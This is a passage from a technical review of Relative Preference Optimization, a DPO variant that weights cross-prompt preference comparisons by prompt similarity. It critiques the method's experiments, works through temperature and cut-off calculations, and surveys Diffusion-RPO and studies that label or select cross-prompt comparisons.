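The total batch size probably changed as well. It was 64 in the main experiments, with eight prompts on each of eight GPUs. Six prompts per GPU cannot add up to 64, because 64 is not divisible by 6. If there were still eight GPUs, two prompts per GPU would give a total of 16, and one pass through 170,000 dialogues would take about 10,600 updates instead of 2,700. The DPO baseline used only the largest batch size, so readers cannot separate the effects of cross-prompt comparisons and the training schedule from the table.

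The judge may also have favoured longer answers, whatever their quality. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025), in *RainbowPO*, point out that DPO often makes answers much longer and that language models acting as judges can favour length. They cite a 2023 finding by Wang and colleagues that, in one set of comparisons, models' win rates correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in their answers. This doesn't prove bias, since better models may give fuller answers, but it makes win rates hard to interpret without answer lengths, which Yin and colleagues don't report.

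The few published examples give no sign that RPO won by writing more. In response to the remark "My wife loves to cook", the DPO model wrote 61 words, most of them questions, and the paired RPO model wrote 32. Paired RPO's answer was shorter than DPO's in three of the four examples. Format could also matter, since paired RPO was the only method to produce a numbered list in the one AlpacaEval example, a request for business advice. Four examples are too few to settle whether length explains RPO's wins, but anyone with the trained models' outputs could find out by comparing answers of similar length.

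### Separating similarity from the size of the weights

Similarity weights in a random batch may have little to do with similarity. Eight dialogues drawn from 170,000 will usually be about unrelated things. If all eight are equally far from one another, the similarity weights are identical to diagonal weights, with one value for the same-prompt pair and another for the rest.

The paired experiments can be read as testing four values of one number, the share of a row's weight that goes to the same-prompt pair. The share is 0.125 with uniform weights of 1/N, 0.8 with diagonal weights and 1 in DPO. With similarity weights, it would be about 0.46 if unrelated dialogues were at distance 0.9. The best result may have come from a good choice of share. Yin and colleagues could have checked this by running diagonal weights with α near 0.46, but they report only α = 0.8.

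The unpaired result raises a similar doubt. Unpaired batches have no same-prompt comparison, so eight unrelated prompts get nearly equal weights. At τ = 0.75, a prompt at distance 0.7 gets only about 1.5 times the weight of one at distance 1.0. This near-uniform weighting scored 75.00%, against 68.36% for uniform weights. Either the batches contained more close prompts than expected, or some other difference between the runs raised the score by 6 or 7 points. If it was some other difference, the gain of paired RPO over DPO is no larger than differences unrelated to similarity.

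A better control would keep the same weights but assign the cross-prompt ones without regard to meaning. The program would shuffle the embeddings among the prompts in the batch before computing distances, so the egg question might receive the embedding of the question about Peru. Each prompt would still be at distance 0 from itself, so the same-prompt weights would stay on the diagonal, and the weights in each row would still sum to 1.

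Suppose a batch of eight prompts is made up of four pairs, with a distance of 0.2 between the prompts in a pair and 0.9 between any others. With τ at 0.5, the weights in each row are 0.38 for the same-prompt comparison, 0.25 for the close prompt and 0.06 for each of the other six. After shuffling, the 0.25 weight lands on the close prompt only one time in seven. If RPO with real weights beat RPO with shuffled weights, prompt similarity would be the natural explanation. If the two did equally well, RPO's gain would have to come from the sizes of the weights or from cross-prompt comparisons in general.

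This test works only if the batches contain close prompts. Shuffling changes nothing if all the distances are equal or if the batch has only two examples. A developer should therefore record the weights first, and group related prompts into batches if the cross-prompt weights are nearly uniform. The test also needs several training runs and more than 256 comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, the standard error of the difference would fall from 3.8 points to about 1.4.

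### Later tests

A limited search found no independent repetition of these language-model experiments, on the original models or newer ones, and no published run of the shuffled control. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024), which applies the method to image generators, is by largely the same team.

Test results for Yin and colleagues' method are hard to search for because many other methods are also abbreviated RPO. *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (2025) uses hints and reflection to create preference pairs with a stronger contrast. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) is about instructions with many requirements, and *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) trains on numerical rewards for the responses. *RPO* (2025), short for Retrieval Preference Optimization, compares answers written with and without retrieved documents. Gains for any of these methods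 are not evidence for similarity weights. The benchmark site Wizwand lists three maths and reasoning scores under the title of Yin and colleagues' paper, but the paper contains no such tests, and the scores may belong to another RPO method.

Zhao and colleagues note that each new variant of DPO is claimed to outperform the original but that fair comparisons are scarce, which is a reason to want an outside test. When they tested seven types of modification under common conditions, they found only four effective. For example, adding a fixed target margin to ordinary DPO steadily lowered performance as the margin grew. Their main table of methods does not include Relative Preference Optimization, and cross-prompt comparison is not among the seven types.

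The search found one independent use of the method, in robotics. Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026), in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, trained robot arms to fold clothes in a user's preferred style. Each model learned from 60 demonstrations of the wanted style and 60 of an unwanted one. There were no prompts, so they based the RPO weights on the similarity of camera images. The weights multiplied the loss from outside the sigmoid.

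Across nine folding tasks, scored from 0 to 1, RPO averaged 0.61 and DPO 0.55. RPO had the higher mean in six tasks, but if the two methods were equally good, it would still lead in at least six about a quarter of the time. Most of the difference came from one task with sleeves, where RPO scored 0.685 and DPO 0.350. In the other eight tasks, RPO's average gain was only 0.02. Each score is based on ten attempts, and the results varied widely.

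Moletta and colleagues also combined the similarity weights with KTO, then ran it again with every weight set to 1. Performance was consistently lower without the weights, on two tasks and with 20 to 95 demonstrations of the wanted style. This comparison isolates the effect of the weights better than the one between RPO and DPO, because the weights average 1 and stay outside the sigmoid, so removing them does not change the effective β. However, these weights emphasise demonstrations that look like examples of the opposite style. They may help by focusing training on hard cases, which is different from comparing a good answer to one prompt with a bad answer to another.

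## From equal weights to discarding distant pairs

In RPO, the temperature τ controls how quickly a comparison loses weight as its two prompts get further apart. A developer could instead discard every comparison whose prompts are more than a certain distance apart. Either way, the developer chooses how much comparisons between different prompts count. At one extreme, each chosen response is compared only with the rejected response to its own prompt, and at the other, it is compared with every rejected response in the batch, all weighted equally.

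### From a very small tau to a very large one

Suppose a batch contains preference pairs on distinct prompts. As τ approaches zero, exp(−d / τ) goes to 0 for every positive distance, so the same-prompt comparison gets all the weight in its row. The other comparisons' scores become 0, so each has a loss of log 2, or 0.693, whatever the policy does, and has no effect on the gradient. Only DPO's gradient remains, multiplied by a constant. The reported loss would still differ from DPO's, because in a batch of eight, 56 of the 64 comparisons stay at 0.693, and the average can't fall below 0.607 even if the policy orders every pair perfectly.

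This limit requires paired data. In an unpaired batch, a tiny τ puts all the weight in each chosen response's row on the closest prompt, however far away it is. The prompts must also be distinct, because two copies of one prompt are at distance 0 and share the weight equally.

As τ grows, exp(−d / τ) approaches 1 at every distance, so all the comparisons in a row approach equal weight. The table shows the steps in between for a batch of eight prompts, each at distance 0.9 from the others.

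| τ | Same-prompt weight | Each cross-prompt weight | Effective number of comparisons per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.839 | 0.023 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.464 | 0.077 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 0.260 | 0.106 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 0.146 | 0.122 | 8.0 |

Most of the change happens between 0.25 and 1, so trying values of 2, 5 and 10 would be close to running the same experiment three times. A developer can work backwards from the share s that the same-prompt comparison should have. In a batch of M prompts at a typical distance d from each other,

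τ = d / log[s × (M − 1) / (1 − s)]

A share of 0.8 in this batch requires a τ of 0.27.

The effective numbers in the table describe the first training step. With RPO's inside weights, the reach grows during training even though τ stays the same. At τ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the effective number based on the actual forces rises from 3.9 at the first step to 5.5 when every margin is 20.

### The trade-off between bias and variance

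Including pairs from less similar prompts gives each chosen response more comparisons, which can average out noise, but it also brings in differences between prompts. Statisticians call the random part of an estimate's error its variance and the systematic part its bias.

A simple calculation shows how the two combine. Suppose a developer wants to estimate some quantity on one prompt, such as how strongly people prefer detailed answers. The prompt supplies one measurement with a noise variance of 1. Seven other prompts supply equally noisy measurements, but the true value on each of them is higher by an offset b. If the developer averages all eight with the weights above, the expected squared error is

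(total weight on the other prompts)² × b² + 1 / (effective number)

| τ | b = 0.3 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 2.34 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 3.04 |

Equal weights are almost ideal when the prompts barely differ. The best τ in the table is 0.5 for an offset of 1 and 0.25 for an offset of 2. Offsets add less error if they point in different directions. At τ = 0.5, independent random offsets with a variance of 1 would add 0.04 to the squared error, whereas a shared offset of 1 adds 0.29.

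The ideal reach is shorter when each prompt has more labels. If the offset is 1 and each prompt has one label, the seven other prompts should have 47% of the total weight. With ten labels per prompt, they should have only 9%, because the prompt's own labels already give a fairly precise estimate.

RPO reduces noise by less than the effective number suggests, because this calculation treats each cross-prompt comparison as an independent measurement, while RPO reuses the same responses without new labels.

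### A gradual weight or a cut-off

One formula covers both options:

weight = exp[−(d / c)^k]

With k = 1, this is the usual exponential weight, and c is the temperature. As k grows, the curve becomes flatter up to distance c and then drops more steeply, approaching a hard cut-off at c. The table shows the weights for the earlier cooking prompts with c = 0.5.

| Prompt | Distance | k = 1 | k = 4 | Hard cut-off |
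|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long should I boil an egg? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minutes needed for a firm yolk | 0.04 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1 |
| How do I poach salmon? | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 1 |
| What is the capital of Peru? | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.0000001 | 0 |

The exponential weight and the cut-off both give an effective number of about 3, but the question about Peru has 5% of the total weight under the first and none under the second.

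The best argument for a cut-off is that a small share like this matters more in a large batch. With 64 prompts at distance 0.9 from each other and τ at 0.5, the 63 cross-prompt comparisons in a row together have 91% of the row's weight. A cut-off at a distance of 0.5 would remove them all, whatever the batch size.

The drawback of a cut-off is that a prompt at distance 0.49 counts in full and one at 0.51 doesn't count at all, although a different encoder could easily reverse their order. Exponential weighting gives them weights of 0.38 and 0.36. Discarding the other prompts is also never ideal in the calculation with offsets, because their ideal weight is above zero however large the offset. A cut-off makes more sense if the developer doesn't know the offsets and suspects that a few are enormous.

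Mohamed and colleagues present Sem-DPO's weight exp(−α × d) as a smooth version of a filter that discards examples beyond a distance c. They claim that the two losses differ by at most M × (1 − exp(−αc)), where M is the largest possible loss on one example. Their proof covers only the gap between the two weights just inside the cut-off. Just outside it, the filter's weight is 0 and the smooth weight is still exp(−αc), which may be the larger gap. At α = 0, the smooth weight is 1 everywhere and Sem-DPO is plain DPO, yet the claimed bound is 0, which would mean that filtering never changes the loss. The correct bound is M times the larger of the two gaps, and it is never below M / 2. The exponential weight therefore approximates a cut-off poorly near the boundary. Their 2025 experiments did not include a model trained with the filter.

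A limited search found no study that trained a language model on preferences with a hard cut-off on the distance between prompts. The closest results concern other thresholds. *COIG-P* (2025), which introduces a Chinese preference dataset, describes a test that discarded pairs if a language model's scores for the two responses were too close. The researchers took 1,000 queries and trained a 7-billion-parameter model at each threshold. Performance generally rose up to a threshold of 2.0 and then gradually declined. A cut-off on prompt distance might have a similar optimum, but this is only an analogy, because prompt distance is very different from a gap in quality between two responses.

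Choosing a single threshold may also be difficult. *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (2025), which deals with similarity between answers, adapts its thresholds because typical similarities vary so much between tasks and even between queries. Prompt similarities probably vary in the same way. A threshold of 0.5 might exclude almost nothing from a dataset of recipes but nearly everything from a general dataset.

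Filters based on similarity should not always remove the distant examples. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) aims to stop preference training from damaging a model's general abilities. It compares the words in each preference example with those in general-purpose data and treats high similarity as a risk, on the theory that similar examples change the same parts of the model.

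Random selection is a compromise between weighting and discarding. *SPROUT* (2026), a method for choosing prompts to train image generators, scores prompts by their predicted usefulness. Taking only the highest-scoring prompts would make each batch less varied, so it accepts each prompt with a probability that depends on its score. A developer could likewise keep each cross-prompt comparison with probability exp(−d / τ) and give those kept full weight. On average, this produces the same gradient as an outside weight equal to that probability, and distant comparisons still appear occasionally.

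### Prompts with no close neighbours

In paired data, a prompt whose neighbours all lie beyond the cut-off still has its own rejected response, so it trains as it would in DPO. But RPO's inside weights give it a different effective β from other prompts. If the program divides each row's weight equally among the remaining comparisons, a prompt with three neighbours has a weight of 0.25 on each of its four comparisons, which reduces a β of 0.1 to 0.025, while the isolated prompt keeps the full 0.1. Outside weights avoid this side effect.

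The problem is worse in unpaired data, where a chosen response with no close neighbour has no usable comparison. Suppose that the cut-off keeps every pair of prompts on the same topic and discards all others. If 20% of the prompts are about cooking, a chosen cooking response has at least one usable comparison in 83% of batches with eight rejected responses. For a topic that makes up 0.1% of the data, the figure is 0.8%. Cooking examples are already 200 times as common as examples on the rare topic, and each one is also about 100 times as likely to be used in training.

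By contrast, RPO's softmax keeps every chosen response in training, but compares those on rare topics with unrelated answers. A developer could search the whole dataset for each prompt's closest matches and put them in the same batch, or keep single responses on rare topics for a method such as KTO. Either way, they should count the prompts without neighbours before training, because the average effective number can look acceptable even when rare topics have dropped out of training.

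### How Diffusion-RPO changes the method

The best published test of reach comes from image generation. *Diffusion-RPO* adapts RPO to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps to produce an image. The probability of the finished image depends on every possible path through those steps, so computing it is impractical. The method therefore works on one step at a time. It adds known noise to a training image, has the model predict that noise, and measures the squared error. The log-ratio becomes, up to a constant, the reference model's error minus the policy's error, so the policy scores well on a chosen image if it predicts the noise more accurately than the reference model.

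The distances also change because the method embeds each prompt together with its image, using CLIP, an encoder that places text and images in the same space. Two images made from one prompt usually differ, so a same-prompt pair is no longer at distance 0 and may not be the closest in its row. As τ approaches zero, the weight goes to the nearest rejected image and prompt, so the method becomes DPO only if the same-prompt pair is always the nearest. The paper doesn't compare these joint embeddings with embeddings of the prompt alone.

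Diffusion-RPO moves the weights outside the sigmoid because this reportedly gave better results, although the paper includes no figures. This makes its temperature tests easier to interpret than the original RPO's tests on text. Raising τ gives distant pairs more weight in both methods, but in the original RPO it also lowers the effective β.

### Results on human preferences

The researchers trained two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL, on Pick-a-Pic V2, a dataset of people's choices between generated images. Both models are old, and newer training methods exist. For instance, *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) uses preferences between groups of images and reports training about 20 times as fast as earlier leading methods.

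The table gives average scores from HPS, a model that predicts which images people prefer, on the HPS benchmark prompts. Supervised training used only the preferred images.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26.931 | 27.900 |
| Supervised | 27.882 | 27.555 |
| DPO | 27.233 | 28.082 |
| RPO | 27.373 | 28.658 |

RPO beat DPO on both models, and HPS rated its images higher in 60% of head-to-head comparisons on the smaller model and 64% on the larger. But on the smaller model, supervised training had a much higher average than either. By PickScore, another predictor of human choices, RPO beat supervised training on only 32% of these prompts. The researchers suggest that the images in Pick-a-Pic were better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 could produce but worse than XL could, which would explain why copying them helped the smaller model and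 harmed the larger.

RPO's lead over DPO may also partly reflect other differences in training, because the researchers downloaded finished DPO models instead of training their own. This matters most for Stable Diffusion 1.5, where τ was 0.01. At that temperature, an extra 0.01 of distance removes 63% of a comparison's weight. If images for different prompts were even 0.1 further apart than images for the same prompt, cross-prompt comparisons would have almost no influence, and RPO would be nearly the same as DPO. Stable Diffusion XL used a τ of 0.5, at which cross-prompt comparisons can have much more influence, and RPO's lead over DPO was about four times as large on that model.

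An appendix describes a preliminary combination of the similarity weights with ORPO, a method that adds a preference term to supervised training and needs no reference model. On Stable Diffusion XL, the combination raised the best HPS result from 28.084 to 28.660. However, the preference term was also 40 times as strong as in the best ordinary ORPO run, so the similarity weights may not have caused the improvement.

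### Results on a shared style

The researchers also made three datasets of 10,000 pairs, one for each visual style (Van Gogh, pencil sketch and winter). For each pair, they restyled an ordinary image from Pick-a-Pic with image-editing software and labelled the restyled version as preferred. They then measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between the model's output and the restyled training images. FID compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike.

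| Training | Van Gogh, 1.5 | Sketch, 1.5 | Winter, 1.5 | Van Gogh, XL | Sketch, XL | Winter, XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 15.34 | 20.56 | 16.31 | 28.15 | 16.41 | 21.74 |
| DPO | 91.80 | 34.67 | 63.43 | 152.35 | 137.07 | 99.37 |
| RPO | 42.24 | 29.36 | 33.29 | 97.57 | 59.75 | 85.54 |
| Supervised twice | 14.73 | 19.89 | 16.06 | 22.71 | 30.48 | 30.78 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 47.47 | 24.92 | 26.26 | 25.62 | 23.32 | 20.02 |
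| Supervised, then RPO | 13.25 | 17.54 | 14.50 | 17.95 | 15.96 | 15.75 |

RPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons, often by a wide margin. RPO alone did worse than supervised training every time, but supervised training followed by RPO gave the best result in every column. The models generated these images from the training prompts, so the scores measure how well they reproduced the style on those prompts, not new ones.

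### Different tasks, different temperatures

The temperature tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the Van Gogh dataset for the style scores.

| τ | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward | Style FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 27.373 | 21.425 | 0.342 | 31.96 |
| 0.1 | 27.286 | 21.448 | 0.335 | 16.26 |
| 1.0 | 27.245 | 21.417 | 0.320 | 13.66 |
| 2.0 | 27.176 | 21.366 | 0.270 | 13.82 |
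| 5.0 | 27.205 | 21.421 | 0.316 | 13.25 |

The researchers attribute the contrast to the tasks. They think human preferences depend on details specific to each prompt, so pairs with similar prompts help most, while a style is common to the whole dataset, so every pair is useful for learning it.

The style results fit this explanation well. Every chosen image has the style and no rejected image does, so the cross-prompt labels are correct by construction. For example, a Van Gogh castle is a better example of the style than an ordinary picture of a dog. The offset in the earlier calculation is then close to zero, which favours equal weights. FID also stops improving much after τ = 1, as expected if the weights are nearly equal by then.

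The evidence on human preferences is much weaker. HPS fell by only 0.168 between the lowest and highest temperatures, and the researchers report no repeated runs to show how much it varies by chance. ImageReward was also highest at τ = 0.01, but PickScore peaked at 0.1 and a separate score for visual appeal peaked at 2.0, while the CLIP score hardly changed. Both headline results for this model, the HPS of 27.373 and the Van Gogh FID of 13.25, come from the best of the five temperatures. At τ = 2 and τ = 5, RPO's HPS was slightly below DPO's.

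The explanation for style is also incomplete. The two images in a same-prompt pair show the same scene before and after restyling, so they should give the cleanest comparison of style. Yet training mostly on such pairs seems to have made the model worse. The supervised model had an FID of 15.34, and further training raised it to 47.47 with DPO and 31.96 with RPO at τ = 0.01. Much of the benefit of including pairs with less similar prompts may therefore come from avoiding this damage. DPO can widen a margin by making the model worse at the rejected image. Comparing each preferred image with many rejected images at once might limit this, but the published results don't test it.

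### What carries over to text

For language models, the best τ probably depends on how widely a preference applies. If annotators always prefer British spelling or answers under 100 words, an answer about eggs and an answer about Peru can both help teach the rule, so a high τ is reasonable. If they prefer the answer with the correct boiling time for an egg, the answer about Peru doesn't help. Most preference datasets contain both kinds of judgement, so a single τ is a compromise. This is an inference from experiments on images, and no text experiment in the published work on RPO separates the two kinds.

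The temperatures do not transfer to other setups because they depend on the encoder, the batch size and whether the embedding includes the response. A developer would do better to choose a target share for the same-prompt comparison and calculate τ from the distances in their own data. With eight prompts at distance 0.9, the three temperatures that Yin and colleagues tested on text correspond to effective numbers of 1.4, 3.9 and 5.9. The win rates did not clearly differ across this fairly broad range.

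Yin and colleagues also advise adjusting τ whenever β changes, although they kept τ at 0.5 in their own tests of β. The advice makes sense for inside weights, so a test of reach in text should use outside weights, as Diffusion-RPO does, or correct β for each value of τ. The test could also compare the gradual weight with a hard cut-off that has the same average effective number, and report results separately for prompts with many neighbours and prompts with none.

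## Collecting real judgements across prompts

Comparing answers to two distant prompts can mislead training for two reasons. The prompts may be so different that the comparison reveals little about which answers are good, or the comparison may be reasonable but mislabelled, because no one judges it in RPO. A small similarity weight reduces the harm in both cases, whereas having an annotator judge the pair removes only the second problem. Studies that collected labels for cross-prompt pairs therefore help to separate the two problems.

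### An impossible question and an easy one

Suppose a dataset contains two preference pairs, and the rewards measure how useful each response is to the person asking.

| Question | Response | Label | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which numbers will win next week's lottery? | Nobody can predict them. | Chosen | 0.5 |
| Which numbers will win next week's lottery? | 4, 11, 19, 23, 30 and 41. | Rejected | −2 |
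| How long should I boil an egg? | About ten minutes, then put it in cold water. | Chosen | 3 |
| How long should I boil an egg? | Boil it for a while, at least eight minutes. | Rejected | 1.5 |

RPO treats the chosen lottery response as better than the rejected egg response. But the lottery response's reward is lower by 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model annotators would prefer it only 27% of the time. The lottery question is impossible to answer, so even the best response to it is less useful here than a poor response to the easy egg question. A small similarity weight would limit the effect of this error but not correct it.

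An annotator judging usefulness would usually reverse the label, but the corrected label mostly reflects the questions. A reward model could fit it by lowering the reward for every response to the lottery question, and "Nobody can predict them" would still be the best of those responses. A correct cross-prompt label may therefore do little to help a model choose between two answers to the same prompt.

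### Why random pairs might get more accurate labels

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) make the theoretical case for labelling pairs of responses to different prompts. They point out that the Bradley-Terry model does not require both responses to answer the same prompt. They study separate reward models, which score a prompt and response directly and so avoid RPO's problem with Z(x).

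They start from the idea that annotators make more mistakes when two responses are nearly equal in quality. They assume that an annotator picks the better response with probability σ(a × gap), where the gap is the absolute difference in reward and a measures the annotator's ability. When a = 0, the annotator chooses at random.

Suppose a is 1 and the rewards of the responses to any one prompt follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. The difference between two such rewards has a variance of 2, and the annotator picks the better response 72.5% of the time on average. The paper gives 67.5%, apparently because its calculation doesn't double the variance. If the responses answer different prompts, any difference between the prompts' average rewards widens the typical gap between the two rewards, so the labels become more accurate.

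| Variance of the prompts' average rewards | Correct cross-prompt labels | Share of the variance due to the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 77.8% | 50% |
| 4 | 84.3% | 80% |

Sun and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, cross-prompt labels are at least as accurate on average as same-prompt labels. The rewards on every prompt must follow the same symmetric, single-peaked distribution, though its centre and width may vary. Accuracy must depend only on the gap between the two answers' rewards, and must rise with that gap at a diminishing rate. The requirement that accuracy depend only on the gap is the most doubtful, because people may find it harder to compare an answer about eggs with one about lotteries than to compare two answers about eggs, even if the gap is the same.

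More accurate labels are also not always more useful. In the bottom row of the table, the prompts account for four-fifths of the variance, so many of the easy comparisons are easy because one question is much easier to answer than the other. Elsewhere in the same paper, Sun and colleagues give a reason to prefer harder comparisons. They prove that a reward model's estimates converge to the true rewards, apart from a constant, assuming that few comparisons have a nearly certain outcome, and conclude that annotators should compare responses fairly close in reward.

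### Results with simulated annotators

Sun and colleagues tested the idea as part of a study with over 12,000 training runs. They used six language models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, LLaMA3-8B and a version of each further trained on demonstrations by GPT-4. Each model wrote ten responses to every training prompt in two sets of Anthropic dialogues, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Each set has about 42,000 of these prompts.

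Existing open-source reward models, which the researchers call golden reward models, labelled these responses in place of human annotators. A program then added errors to the labels using the formula above with a = 1. Each run in the main comparison used 40,000 labels. Same-prompt training compared two responses to one prompt, while cross-prompt training compared responses from two prompts that the program picked at random, without considering similarity.

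The researchers trained three types of reward model on the labels and used each to pick the best of 500 responses to every test prompt. They scored the picks with the golden reward model. Cross-prompt labels led to better picks on both datasets. The paper calls the improvement substantial but shows it only in charts, without exact figures.

Cross-prompt labels helped more when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. In one test, the researchers ranked each prompt's ten responses by golden reward and used the middle two, which were close in quality. Same-prompt labels on these pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt labels helped greatly. When the researchers used the best and worst of the ten instead, cross-prompt labels added much less, although they did no obvious harm.

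Randomly chosen responses to one prompt had about the same average gap in reward as the middle two, so a large benefit may be normal when a single model writes both responses. But a developer can also increase the variety within each prompt. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a human-annotated dataset, paired responses from different models for each prompt. This might provide some of the same benefit without asking anyone to compare answers across prompts.

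*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), an oral presentation at the major machine-learning conference ICLR, shows in simulation that random pairs can improve a reward model when the labels follow a consistent scale. The simulation can't show whether people would give good cross-prompt labels, because it uses a golden reward model, which scores every response on one scale by construction. That scale may be arbitrary if the model's developers trained it only on same-prompt comparisons, as is common.

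### Asking people to compare answers to different prompts

Bansal and colleagues collected judgements of this kind from people and from ChatGPT. They used Reddit posts with summaries and the helpfulness part of the Anthropic dialogues. For each prompt, they randomly kept one of the two responses, paired it with a response to another prompt, and asked which response better answered its own prompt. For the ChatGPT labels, they asked twice, reversing the order of the responses the second time, and counted a changed answer as a tie.

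The roughly 50,000 ChatGPT comparisons, including same-prompt ones, cost $100, or about 0.2 cents each. The 2,000 comparisons by human annotators cost $720, or 36 cents each. Using ChatGPT made the training labels affordable, but the resulting tests reflect ChatGPT's judgements more than people's.

Bansal and colleagues also looked at cross-prompt pairs in which one response had won its same-prompt comparison and the other had lost, which provides a check on RPO's constructed labels. RPO would always label the winner as better, but the annotators, including ChatGPT, preferred it in only 52% of cases. They preferred the loser in 19% and called the rest ties. Excluding ties, RPO's label would match the annotators' choice about 73% of the time, compared with 83% in the favourable case of equally answerable prompts and perfect annotators. Some of the disagreement is noise, because annotators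 also disagree about same-prompt pairs.

RPO also never compares two chosen responses or two rejected ones. Bansal and colleagues found that annotators had a clear preference in 71% of such cases. For example, one rejected response suggested that a scratching dog might have dry skin and need a bath. Another, written for a request for chili recipes, was only a statement of having no experience in cooking. Annotators preferred the advice about the dog because it at least answered the question. These labels add information that the original preference pairs do not contain.

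### Joint Preference Optimization

Bansal and colleagues trained on their labels with Joint Preference Optimization (JPO), which uses the probability of the prompt and response together. If q is the log-ratio of the prompt itself, meaning the log of its probability as text under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [margin + q(winning prompt) − q(losing prompt)])

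When the prompts are the same, the two q terms cancel and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. When they differ, the q terms can take the place of the missing Z(x) terms. To see this, consider a model that may choose both the prompt and the response to maximise reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The best probability of the combination is

p*(x, y) = p_ref(x, y) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

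This Z is the same for all prompts, so it cancels in any comparison. In the earlier example with β = 1, the better response to the first prompt had the same reward as both responses to the second, but its log-ratio was 0.380 and theirs were 0. If the reference model considers the two prompts equally likely, the best values of q are −0.208 for the first prompt and 0.172 for the second. The total is then 0.172 for all three responses, which matches their equal rewards.

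The q terms also affect what the model learns from a label. Suppose an annotator prefers the poor egg answer to the honest lottery answer. With RPO's scores, training on this label would raise the probability of the poor egg answer and lower that of "Nobody can predict them", although both changes are undesirable. JPO can partly fit the label by making the egg question more probable, which matters little if users write the prompts. But the loss doesn't force the model to fit the label this way, so JPO may still shift the responses' probabilities in the wrong direction.

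### How much JPO improved on DPO

Bansal and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on their ChatGPT labels, then asked ChatGPT to compare the trained model's responses to 500 test prompts with the responses in the dataset. The table gives the win rates as percentages, averaged over three training runs and three sampling temperatures.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 43.8 | 57.4 |
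| DPO | 67.7 | 71.7 |
| KTO | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| JPO | 72.9 | 75.0 |

JPO beat DPO by 5.2 percentage points on summaries and 3.3 on dialogues. If each result were based on 500 independent comparisons, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.9 points. Averaging over runs and using the same prompts for each model should reduce that error, so the summary result is fairly good evidence of a gain, while the dialogue result is less certain.

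JPO also had about twice as many labels, because it used both same-prompt and cross-prompt comparisons. When Bansal and colleagues replaced half of the same-prompt labels for summaries with cross-prompt labels, keeping the total fixed, JPO scored 71.9%. It scored 71.7% with cross-prompt labels alone. The extra labels therefore do not explain most of the gain on summaries. They could explain more of the gain on dialogues, for which Bansal and colleagues report no test with equal numbers of labels.

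The run with only cross-prompt labels is the most relevant to similarity weighting. The pairs were random and training gave no extra weight to similar prompts, but the model still beat DPO by 4 points on summaries. KTO, which does not compare responses in pairs, almost matched it, so some other difference between the losses may account for part of the gain over DPO. Summaries are also a favourable case, because every prompt sets the same task and annotators can apply similar standards even when the posts are about unrelated subjects.

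The summary win rate rose from 42.4% with 100 cross-prompt comparisons to 71.7% with 9,000, but changed by less than 1 point between 4,000 and 9,000. A dataset of 10,000 prompts with one response each has about 50 million possible pairs, so developers need a way to choose which to label.

JPO also beat DPO by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, after an adjustment for answer length. But this model used no cross-prompt labels. The researchers paired chosen and rejected responses to different prompts without asking anyone to compare them, much as RPO does.

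### Choosing which comparisons to label

Shen and colleagues measure the value of a comparison by its Fisher information, which indicates how precisely the label helps to determine the reward model's parameters. For a model with a single feature, the information is

p × (1 − p) × (difference in the feature)²

where p is the predicted probability that one response wins. The first part is largest when p is 0.5. The second is largest when the model represents the responses very differently, and this is more likely if they answer different prompts.

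| Pair | Difference in feature | p | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar, close contest | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Distant, close contest | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Distant, predictable winner | 2 | 0.98 | 0.08 |

The distant pair with an uncertain outcome is 16 times as informative as the similar pair. The distant pair with a predictable winner is barely more informative than the similar one, because the annotator would almost certainly confirm the model's prediction. This rule often selects distant comparisons for labelling first, whereas similarity weighting gives them less influence.

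Real reward models have many features, so choosing the most informative pairs one at a time could produce a batch of near-copies. Shen and colleagues recommend D-optimal selection, which aims to maximise the determinant of the batch's combined information matrix. A large determinant requires information about many different combinations of features. They apply the method to the reward model's final-layer features, whose weighted sum gives the reward.

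The study compared eight selection rules using three language models and simulated labels from golden reward models. In each round, the researchers drew 500 prompts with ten responses each and sampled 20,000 possible comparisons. Each rule selected 125 to 1,000 of these for labelling, and the researchers then retrained the reward model. D-optimal selection and a version that took earlier labels into account performed best, with both same-prompt and cross-prompt comparisons.

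With cross-prompt comparisons, the reward model usually needed fewer labels to reach the same performance, though the paper shows the savings only as curves and gives no total. The largest improvement came from picking pairs with p closest to 0.5. Within one prompt, this rule may often pick two nearly identical responses, while across prompts it can find responses with similar rewards but very different content, so each label provides more information. This explanation fits the formula, but the study did not test it separately.

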